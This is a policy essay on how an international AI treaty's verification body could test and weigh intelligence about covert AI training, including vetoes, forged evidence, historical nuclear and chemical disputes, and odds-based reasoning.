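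Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention and their council on the IAEA's Board. Neither the convention nor the Board gives an accused state a veto. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The IAEA Board decides by majority, as it did over Syria. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed council to grow, but under a consensus rule each new member could also block an inspection.

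They give the two powers so much control because they think no AI agreement would work without both, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security. They are probably right. But the veto removes the easiest route to a finding of noncompliance, which is a refusal to admit inspectors, like North Korea's in 1993. State B would break no rule by vetoing an inspection of the smelter, because the treaty gives it that right. State A could publicise the veto, and other governments might draw their own conclusions.

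### Why State A's report would reach State B

If State A sent the technical body a detailed report anyway, the body would have to hand it to State B. Paragraph 1 of Article X requires the body to protect state secrets, but paragraph 4 requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", so that each can verify compliance independently, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything from them.

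Whistleblowers face the same danger. Paragraph 2 allows the body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but paragraph 4 has no exception for identities. A lawyer could argue that paragraph 2 overrides paragraph 4 because it is more specific. Even if the engineer's name were withheld, his account might be enough for State B to identify him.

Sharing everything makes more sense for declarations and inspection results. Scher and colleagues expect each power to insist on doing its own analysis. If both receive the same data, neither has to worry that the inspectors are secretly working for the other, as UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq partly were. UNMOVIC took the opposite approach to that worry. It accepted intelligence from governments but collected none for them in return. Countries outside the council would have their intelligence passed to Washington and Beijing,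 with no equivalent right to see what the body held.

The commentary indicates that agencies were not meant to lose their sources. It says that the division must convince intelligence services that the risks to their methods are "minimal", and it mentions originator control as a practice that another division might adapt. But the commentary would not bind anyone, and originator control is incompatible with paragraph 4 as it stands. An exception for intelligence that a state supplies in confidence would remove the contradiction. Without one, it would be sensible for State A to send only the coordinates, leaving the council little basis for judging whether the report was credible.

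### What counts as credible

The treaty does not define "credible information", the standard for an inspection, or "credible evidence", the standard for using force under Article XII. It does not specify how likely a violation must be, whether one source is enough, or whether the accused may see the evidence. It has no procedure for authenticating a document or a training log. The council may hold closed technical sessions, and the technical body is supposed to set standards for governments' monitoring, which could eventually include an authentication procedure.

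The draft agreement defines other terms precisely. For example, it specifies how fast the connections between servers must be for separate machines to count as one cluster. It leaves many details to annexes and marks several of the places where an annex is needed, but it does not mark one for the meaning of "credible".

The omission matters much more for Article XII than for inspections, where a low standard might be desirable. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include hacking to commit sabotage, seizing chips and launching military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must come after other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

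A party does not need a finding from the council before it acts. The treaty therefore sets up a strange order of difficulty:

| What State A wants to do | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask State B for an explanation | A concern | State A |
| Send inspectors to the smelter | "Credible information" | The council, by consensus |
| Obtain a finding of noncompliance | Not specified | The council, apparently by consensus |
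| Sabotage or bomb the smelter | "Credible evidence" | State A |

State A would need State B's agreement to inspect the smelter, but not to destroy it. If State B vetoed the inspection, State A could more easily claim that force was its last resort.

Afterwards, State A would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but not the evidence it had relied on. The council would then review the action, but State A could presumably block a finding that it had misused the article. The other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. State B would be unlikely to keep that promise if it believed the evidence was false.

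Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, and that spelling out the consequences deters cheating and makes misuse easier to recognise. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling. Those are fair arguments for having an article on force, but not for letting the acting state judge its own evidence. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Israel relied on its own assessment of the threat instead of the IAEA's, and under Article XII that assessment would have been enough to begin the strikes.

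The article could also make states less willing to cooperate with inspectors. The treaty requires each country to register the location of every sizeable cluster, and according to the draft, gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to disable if a state cheats. State B might then hide some chips because it feared an attack, even if it had no plan to train a prohibited model. State A could not tell from its satellites whether State B was hiding chips to protect them or to train a prohibited model.

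### Relying on one rival to watch the other

Baker and colleagues examine more closely why national agencies should do the spying, though they offer no treaty text. States have spent decades building these agencies, while the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than finding them itself. Giving an international agency its own spies would also expose every member to a new threat. National agencies already spy on other countries, so using what they find adds less risk.

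Most countries could not check the United States or China this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could trust the United States to verify and enforce China's compliance, because doing so would be in American interests, and trust China to do the same to the United States. That interest is a good reason to expect each power to look hard for violations by the other, but a much weaker reason to believe what either reports. The American officials who presented the case against Iraq in 2003 had a strong interest in looking for weapons, and their claims were still wrong. The argument also fails if both powers decide to cheat and each keeps quiet about the other.

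The chance that someone will inform on a secret project depends partly on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's public credits for GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's for Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A state could still limit a secret project to a small, carefully watched group, and that group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. An intelligence agency would then have fewer people to recruit, although the project would still need people to install chips and maintain the cooling.

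They also consider who should check compliance. A state may trust inspectors from a neutral body more than inspectors from its rival, but a new body would take time to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. That might reassure the people being interviewed, but not so much their government, since the office would still report to the rival.

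Their most useful addition to the MIRI treaty is a list of responses to suggestive but inconclusive evidence, which is what intelligence usually provides. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or organisation more closely. If that did not settle the matter, it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, or demand that the accused state switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The parties enforcing the agreement could also impose a partial penalty, to stop a state from cheating through a series of ambiguous violations.

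This approach would give State A more options than a blocked inspection or an air strike. However, switching off declared chips would not stop an undeclared cluster, and might leave the smelter as State B's only working source of computing power. A partial penalty is also hard to justify when the evidence comes from the accuser, because State A could then harm its rival with an allegation it never had to prove.

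### Secret research that needs few chips

The MIRI treaty also restricts research into better training methods, since a more efficient method would let someone build a dangerous model with fewer operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such limits. Scher co-wrote the treaty and used it as the paper's framework, but did not revise the treaty's text.

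Research can be much harder to find than a training run. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. A cluster that small would be legal under the treaty, and nobody would have to declare it. Satellite images and power records would be almost useless for finding it. Many ideas need larger experiments to test whether they work at scale, so a serious project would probably become more visible later.

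Scher lists 28 ways to check for banned research and judges informally, without testing them, that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. Agencies could watch people known to have the right skills, follow payments for rented chips, or search for projects nobody had suspected. Most of the resulting evidence would be testimony, messages and stolen files, which a council would find harder to check than a photograph of a building.

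One of his other methods could supply corroboration. A secret project that found a better training method might want to use it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. If inspectors reviewing the code there found an undeclared method, they would have evidence of banned research without relying on an informant. They would still need to show who developed the method, and the check would not help if the project used only secret chips.

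Scher also suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. This would address the veto in the MIRI treaty, because State B would consent when the judge was appointed rather than when it was accused. The judge could also read State A's intelligence without sharing it with the whole council. Scher does not specify how much evidence the judge would need or what State B could see. He points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but that no state has ever requested one. There is therefore no record of how well intelligence would support such a request.

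### Daley's panel for technical disputes

Daley proposes a jointly trusted panel to assess sensitive tests of how well monitoring works and how easily a state could evade it. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. It would not judge whether State B had a secret cluster.

He wants the panel because people can exaggerate technical doubts to block an agreement. During the test ban negotiations, scientists realised that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification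 is impossible.

The panel's work could still help a council weigh intelligence. Suppose State A offered a thermal image of the smelter and said the heat came from chips. If the panel had already tested how often such images confuse chips with ordinary industrial equipment, the council would know how much weight to give the image, and State A would not have to describe its satellite. The panel's tests would not help the council decide whether the engineer was telling the truth.

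Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check what monitors have collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". This is nearly the opposite of the MIRI rule that the technical body must filter nothing. He argues that states restrict access because they fear espionage, which leaves more doubt about their compliance and leads their rivals to demand more access. Sending every inspection result to both powers would probably make that cycle worse. But he accepts that no such safeguard can control what a national agency works out from other sources, so State A would still learn things about State B that State B could not audit.

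Governments could begin the tests without a treaty. Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in its monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process and proposes short rounds of testing, which national or unofficial groups could start. American and Chinese researchers could each try to hide a small cluster in their own country and see which methods found it. They could publish how often each method succeeded without revealing anything about a real military site.

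## How an AI verification body could test and weigh intelligence

The draft AI agreements leave open how a verification body should test what governments give it. The earlier disputes offer some guidance:

| Dispute | What a government supplied | What outsiders could check | Who decided | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | American satellite images of two suspected waste stores | Plutonium and waste samples from the declared plant | IAEA Board, 28 to 2 | None. Nobody from outside has examined either site. |
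| Syria, 2011 | American intelligence, and images from two unnamed governments | Uranium particles, river pumps and commercial images | IAEA Board, 17 to 6 | Inspectors confirmed the reactor in 2026. |
| Iraq, the Niger letters, 2003 | Letters about a uranium sale, from the United States | Dates, names and genuine letters from Niger | IAEA officials, who reported to the Security Council | The CIA accepted that the letters were forgeries. |
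| Iraq, mobile laboratories, 2003 | An informant's story, from Germany through the United States | The warehouse he had described | Nobody. The Security Council never voted on the claim. | The story was false. |
| Iran, alleged studies, 2005–2015 | Over a thousand pages, reportedly from the United States | Interviews, published papers and two workshops | IAEA Board, which closed the file without ruling on the documents | The archive that Israel stole partly supports them. |
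| Iran, 2018–2025 | The stolen archive and a tip about Turquzabad, from Israel | Uranium at three sites | IAEA Board, 19 to 3 | Inspectors have had too little access since the 2025 war to learn much more. |
| Yellow rain, 1981–1982 | American claims about toxins | Refugees and the samples people handed over | UN experts, who called the charge unproven | Most of the yellow material was bee droppings. |
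| The 9M729 missile, 2014–2019 | American claims, with secret briefings for allies | A closed canister on display | No impartial body | Wreckage in Ukraine supports the claim. |
| Laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | Russian documents | The papers themselves | Treaty members, who reached no consensus, and the Security Council, which rejected an inquiry | None that supports the charge |

In every case the accuser was a rival or enemy of the state it accused. Several of the accusations were still correct, so hostility alone is a poor reason to reject a report. The accuser's confidence is also a weak sign that a report is accurate, since American officials sounded as sure about the Iraqi trucks as they did about the Russian missile.

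It mattered much more whether impartial inspectors could visit the site the accuser named while evidence was still there. Inspectors needed only a few hours at the warehouse to contradict the story about the trucks. In the missile dispute, the United States was probably right, but there were no inspectors to check its claim. The confirmation in Syria came 15 years after the Board's finding, and an AI verification body could not wait nearly that long.

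Only the Niger letters were certainly forgeries. Most of the other disputes were about what genuine material meant or whether a witness was telling the truth. Forgery may be a larger problem for an AI agreement, because most of the evidence would be digital and AI tools make digital records easy to fake. The table also can't show how often intelligence is right, since it includes famous disputes and leaves out tips that inspectors settled quietly.

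### Whether secrecy makes governments share more

A verification body can only test intelligence that governments are willing to show it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied whether governments share more with an organisation that can keep their secrets. A draft chapter of their *Secrets in Global Governance* describes the options of a government that has caught a rival cheating. If it publishes everything, the rival learns how to avoid detection next time. If it removes the sensitive details, other states have little reason to believe it. It could show the details only to close allies, but it may need the support of more states. The United States, for example, might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

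Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organisation that receives the details in secret, has its own experts test them, and publishes only its conclusions. They estimate in the introduction to *Secrets in Global Governance* that almost half of international organisations already have some process for handling confidential information.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) tested the idea on the IAEA, using new data on the intelligence states had given the Agency and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It found that strengthening the Agency's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

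The first result is plausible, but the effect of better secrecy is hard to separate from other changes. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after an organisation improves its secrecy, and they link the IAEA's reforms to the end of the Cold War. After missing Iraq's secret programme, the Agency was also moving from counting declared material to searching for undeclared activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That change would have given governments more reason to send tips, even if the Agency kept secrets no better than before. The fall in suspected facilities could have still more causes, such as new inspection powers or changes of government.

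Nobody outside the Agency can count all the secret disclosures it receives, either. The undercount probably doesn't explain the result, because an organisation that got better at keeping secrets would appear to outsiders to receive less intelligence, not more.

Carnegie and Carson say that the organisations they studied rarely leaked, but one official admitted that member states expected a few countries known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems. The protection was still useful because it kept most other countries out. Under an AI agreement, State B would probably be one of the few countries able to get in, and it is the country State A most needs to hide its source from.

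Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* gives another reason for secrecy, arguing that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules because it shows how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. A verification body might therefore do less damage by first investigating a report privately, especially if the report turns out to be wrong.

### Why a large file no longer proves much

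In 2011 the IAEA thought the alleged studies documents were probably genuine, partly because they were so extensive and complex. That argument would be much weaker for a file about an AI project today. A language model can write thousands of pages of emails, meeting notes and software, and a forger can use another model to check them for contradictions.

A forger using an AI model still needs facts about the real project, such as which transformer at the smelter failed in April or who was on leave that week. The model cannot supply these without records from the smelter. The verification body should look for details like these and check them against records that State A did not supply. As with the names in the Iranian files, correct details are good evidence only if a forger was unlikely to know them.

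Programs for detecting AI-generated text and images would help less. Their developers train them on the output of existing AI tools, so they can miss the output of newer ones, and a government could keep revising a forgery until the programs no longer flagged it. Genuine files may also contain AI-generated text, since engineers use AI to translate messages and write code.

### Satellite images

A forger could take a real picture of the smelter and add rows of cooling units to the roof. Analysts would check whether the shadows fit the stated time, whether a satellite was overhead, and whether the weather matched, but a careful government would get these details right. The verification body would do better to buy archived pictures of the same place from several companies, because State A would then have to corrupt their archives too.

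Some camera makers and software companies now attach a signed record to an image, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The signature can show who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't captured. A signature would do even less to authenticate State A's satellite images, because State A would control the signing key and could sign a fake.

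An image from State A reveals how sharp its cameras are and when one of its satellites was overhead. It can also prompt the accused to destroy evidence. Carnegie and Carson recount that after Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had mass graves dug up and the evidence scattered. State A could often avoid these risks by giving only the coordinates and a range of dates.

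### Chip ledgers

A chip ledger lists which chips exist and who holds them. State A could forge one by adding a sale to a company connected with State B, and State B could forge its own by listing chips that had secretly been melted down. Altering a ledger doesn't require AI, but AI would help to produce matching invoices and correspondence.

The verification body could compare the ledger with records held by the manufacturer, the shipping company, customs and the banks. Each keeps records for its own reasons, so a forger would have to change all of these records or find one that nobody checks.

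Inspectors can also check a ledger against the hardware. Suppose 5 per cent of the chips on State B's declared list had left for the smelter. If inspectors asked to see 60 chips chosen at random from the list, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The check works only if State B can't bring chips back before the inspectors reach them.

Nvidia puts a secret key in each H100, which the chip can use to answer a random challenge and prove its identity even if its label is false. Baker and colleagues point out that security features inside chips are only as trustworthy as the supplier. Chinese officials might suspect that an American manufacturer could give the US government copies of the keys, so the body would still need shipping records and inspectors who can examine the hardware.

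As with the Blackwell serial numbers, a complete ledger would be safer to hand over than the one page a spy had photographed.

### Messages

Messages would be the easiest of these records to fake. A language model can imitate an engineer's style from a few published posts, and other tools can clone a manager's voice from a short recording. But messages may also be the only evidence of what managers knew.

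Some emails can be authenticated. Many mail servers sign the messages they send, and anyone with the server's old public key can later confirm that a message passed through it and that the signed parts have not changed. The check would not detect a message that State A's hackers sent from a hijacked account or signed with a stolen key. Chat messages are often harder to authenticate. The designers of Signal, a popular encrypted app, deliberately made it impossible for recipients to prove cryptographically to anyone else who wrote a message.

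The body would therefore have to rely mostly on what the messages describe. If one message complains about a power failure at 3 a.m. on 9 April, inspectors can ask the electricity company for its records. An accurate complaint would show that the writer knew something about the site, but not that the rest of the conversation was real.

Messages are also the most dangerous evidence to hand over. State B could look up who received each one, and it might have given every recipient slightly different wording to trace leaks. State A could instead tell the body about the power failure without quoting anyone.

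### Training logs and code

A training log typically records how many steps a model has completed, how well it is performing and how fast the chips are working. Published formulas predict how a model improves with more computing power, so a forger can use them to calculate a believable performance curve.

Inspectors could catch some fakes with simple arithmetic. Suppose a log claimed that 10,000 H100s had done 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, those chips could do only about a quarter of that even at full speed. The inspectors would need a very good explanation before they relied on the log. But a competent forger would do the same calculation and choose numbers that were physically possible.

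The body could run a better test if the supplied material includes copies of the model saved during training. It could start from one copy, repeat a short part of the training on its own chips, and check whether the result is close to the next copy. Baker and colleagues describe similar checks for declared training. They say researchers have not worked out how to design code and data checks that catch someone trying to fool the test, or how to build clusters that both sides trust. Chips could also keep secure records of their own activity, but State B would be unlikely to turn that feature on in a hidden cluster.

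Another test uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) to test whether one model was a modified version of another. They examined more than 40 modified versions of openly documented models and found clear traces of the original's training order in nearly all of them.

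Inspectors could adapt this test to a stolen log. If the log lists the training data in order, and State B's model has memorized the later items better, the log probably belongs to that model. Inspectors would need the data, some access to the model, and the date State A obtained the log. If State B had already released the model by then, State A could have measured which items it had memorized best and forged a log to match.

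State A could deal with this by giving the body a cryptographic hash of the log as soon as State A obtained the log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If State A had to produce the log later, the body could use the hash to confirm that State A had held the same file before the model came out.

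Code is harder to date. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, lets the author set the name and date on each change, so an AI tool could produce a large project with years of invented history. Running the code would show whether it works, but not whether anyone used it at the smelter. A match with unpublished code that inspectors had found at one of State B's declared sites would be much better evidence, as long as State A could not have stolen that code too.

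Sharing logs or code carries the same risk as sharing copies of the Iranian documents, because the specific version shared can reveal who leaked it.

### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Fabricating the weights of a capable model is close to impossible, because producing them takes a lot of computing power. State A could still take a model from somewhere else, modify it and claim that it came from the smelter.

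*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to detect some kinds of borrowing. Its tests compared the weights of 21 public models in 210 pairs and correctly identified all 69 pairs with a shared origin. The body could use similar tests to compare the supplied weights with those of every public model. It could also ask State A to let inspectors compare the supplied weights with its own companies' models, although State A might leave one out.

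If the weights matched a model that State B was using, they would be very strong evidence that State B had the model. But they would not show where it had been trained or on how many chips. The body would still need logs, chip records or an inspection to establish that.

Giving the weights to the body would reveal that State A had broken into State B's most closely guarded storage. It would also create another copy of a model that may be dangerous. State A could instead keep its copy on a computer without a network connection and let inspectors run the tests there.

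### An example in odds

The body also needs a way to combine what it learns. Suppose that, before any report arrives, there is a 5 per cent chance that State B is training a prohibited model at the smelter, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that State A's agencies would send a report like the one the body has received in half of the cases where the violation was real, and in a tenth of the cases where it wasn't. The report is then five times as likely if the violation is real, so it raises the odds to 5 to 19, or a probability of about 21 per cent.

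| What the body has | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Two independent reports | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| One report from a rival with a motive to forge it | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| One report of normal weight, then an incriminating inspection | 100 to 19 | 84% |

For the rival with a motive, the chance of receiving a report when there is no violation rises from a tenth to a quarter. The report is then only twice as likely if there is a violation as if there isn't. The suspicion of forgery therefore makes the report weaker evidence, but not worthless.

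In the last row, inspectors find something 20 times more likely if the violation is real than if it is not, such as racks, cabling and cooling for a large cluster whose chips have been removed. The same discovery would raise the probability to about 68 per cent even if the body had started with the rival's weaker report. If inspectors instead found an ordinary smelter, and that finding was ten times more likely without a violation than with one, the probability would fall from the original 21 per cent to below 3 per cent.

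A 21 per cent chance of a serious violation seems high enough to justify a visit but far too low for a finding. The body should therefore send inspectors before it has finished testing every document. The IAEA took more than a year to question Iran about places mentioned in the stolen archive. Fitzpatrick (2019) defended the Agency in *The IAEA's Diligent Investigation of Iran's 'Atomic Archive'*, arguing that it had a duty to investigate thoroughly and impartially. That pace would be far too slow for AI chips, because State B can move them by truck.

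No verification body could know these numbers precisely, and council members would disagree about them. Writing the numbers down would still make it easier to see whether members disagreed about the evidence, about State A's honesty, or about how likely State B was to cheat in the first place.

### Finding out whether two reports share a source

Because of the gap between 57 and 21 per cent, the body has to know whether two reports share a source, even if it never learns who the source is.

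Guessing whether the second report is independent is a poor substitute for finding out. Suppose there is an even chance that it is a copy of the first, and that a copy would always reach the body. The probability then rises only to about 26 per cent, much closer to the 21 per cent for one report than to the 57 per cent for two independent reports. The second report adds little because it would often have arrived whether or not the allegation was true.

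Agencies might answer a few limited questions without naming anyone. The body could ask whether a report used information from another government, whether it rested on a person, a document or an intercept, and roughly when the source learned the facts. If two governments each relied on a person who learned about the smelter in March, the body should suspect that it was the same person.

A reviewer with a security clearance could go further by reading each agency's file on a separate visit and telling the council only whether the sources were the same, different or impossible to compare. Cryptographic methods can compare two lists without revealing either, but they work poorly if one agency knows the engineer by his name and the other by the alias he gave it. A person who reads both files would be more likely to notice that they describe the same man.

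The reviewer could still miss a shared source. Two officials at the smelter might have heard the same rumour in the canteen and reported it to different countries. Their reports would not be independent even though they came from different people.

### Analysts from several states

The body could also ask a small group of cleared analysts to judge the intelligence as a whole, much as the IAEA used outside experts on the Iranian warhead documents. The analysts could read the files at State A's premises without taking copies, then report how much weight the material deserved and where they disagreed.

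Choosing the analysts would be difficult. If State A decides whom to clear, it will tend to choose citizens of friendly countries, and State B will dismiss their conclusions. If State B's citizens take part, State A will withhold its best material. Analysts from the rival states might also carry on their governments' quarrels, as members of the IAEA's Board do. Hibbs wrote in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (2020) that rivalry between Russia and the United States was making the Agency's already difficult work on Iran harder.

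The group would probably work best if its members came from countries outside the dispute and each power could reject a few candidates before any accusation arose. It could tell the council whether two reports were independent and whether State A had left out known doubts. It is unlikely to convince State B, and a council that includes State B's friends might not accept its conclusions either.

### Commercial images and the 1978 satellite proposal

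Commercial imagery is the easiest remedy to adopt, and the IAEA already relies on it. It exposes no source, and both sides can buy the same images. But governments can restrict what the companies supply. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A verification body should therefore have contracts with companies in several countries, preferably including China.

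France proposed a more ambitious solution in 1978, when the United States and the Soviet Union collected most of the useful satellite images. The French Government wanted the United Nations to have its own satellite monitoring agency, which it would build in three stages:

1. The agency would have a centre for processing images that governments supplied.
2. It would build stations to receive data directly from those governments' satellites.
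3. It would have satellites of its own.

The agency would have been able to interpret images itself from the beginning, so it would not have had to accept a government's description of them. It would have been allowed to use the information only for its own tasks. Compulsory contributions, voluntary payments and fees for monitoring particular agreements would have funded it, and an arbitration committee would have settled disputes that the parties could not resolve in other ways.

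The proposal was much more cautious about accusations. A state that suspected a violation could report it, but the agency would need the accused state's consent to investigate. The Security Council could also start an inquiry, though any permanent member could veto it. A satellite can photograph a building without anyone's permission, but State B would probably protect the smelter by refusing consent or using its veto.

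Later that year, the UN General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to have the idea studied, according to Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*. Both superpowers were among the 18 states that abstained. In *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987), Dorn described governments' first reaction as enthusiastic but not committed. A group of experts began work in 1979, and the UN published the group's final study, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, in 1983. Governments never created the agency. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, suggested reviving the idea with civilian as well as military satellites.

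Carnegie and Carson give several reasons why states rarely let an international organisation collect its own intelligence. Governments want to keep the advantage that their agencies give them, they fear that the organisation will one day investigate them, and they don't want to pay for the collection. The first reason fits the superpowers' abstentions well.

An AI verification body needs its own satellites less than the UN did in 1978, because it can buy good images. Owning satellites would still let it look at a site without telling a company, and perhaps that company's government, where it was looking. But the French idea of an independent processing centre seems the better place to start. The centre would need analysts who can recognise data centres from above and spot altered images.

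### Penalties for false reports

A penalty for false reports might discourage forgery, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides a model. If the treaty's Executive Council decides that an inspection request was frivolous or abusive, it may make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request more inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council.

It is hard to tell a lie from a mistake. Many honest tips lead nowhere, and a government that risks a penalty for each one will send fewer. To prove that State A forged a document, the body might also have to learn how State A obtained it, which State A can refuse to explain. A rule against knowingly hiding doubts would be easier to apply. The United States at least mentioned its doubts when it gave the IAEA the Niger letters. A government that withheld such doubts would deserve a penalty even if it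 had not forged anything.

The body could also keep a private record of how each government's tips turn out. If five of State A's last 20 tips had led inspectors to undeclared chips, that record would be a better basis for judging the next tip than the council's general opinion of State A. But 20 tips is a small sample, and a government planning one important deception could send several accurate reports first. A good record should therefore make inspectors quicker to visit a site, but the council should still require the same evidence for a finding.
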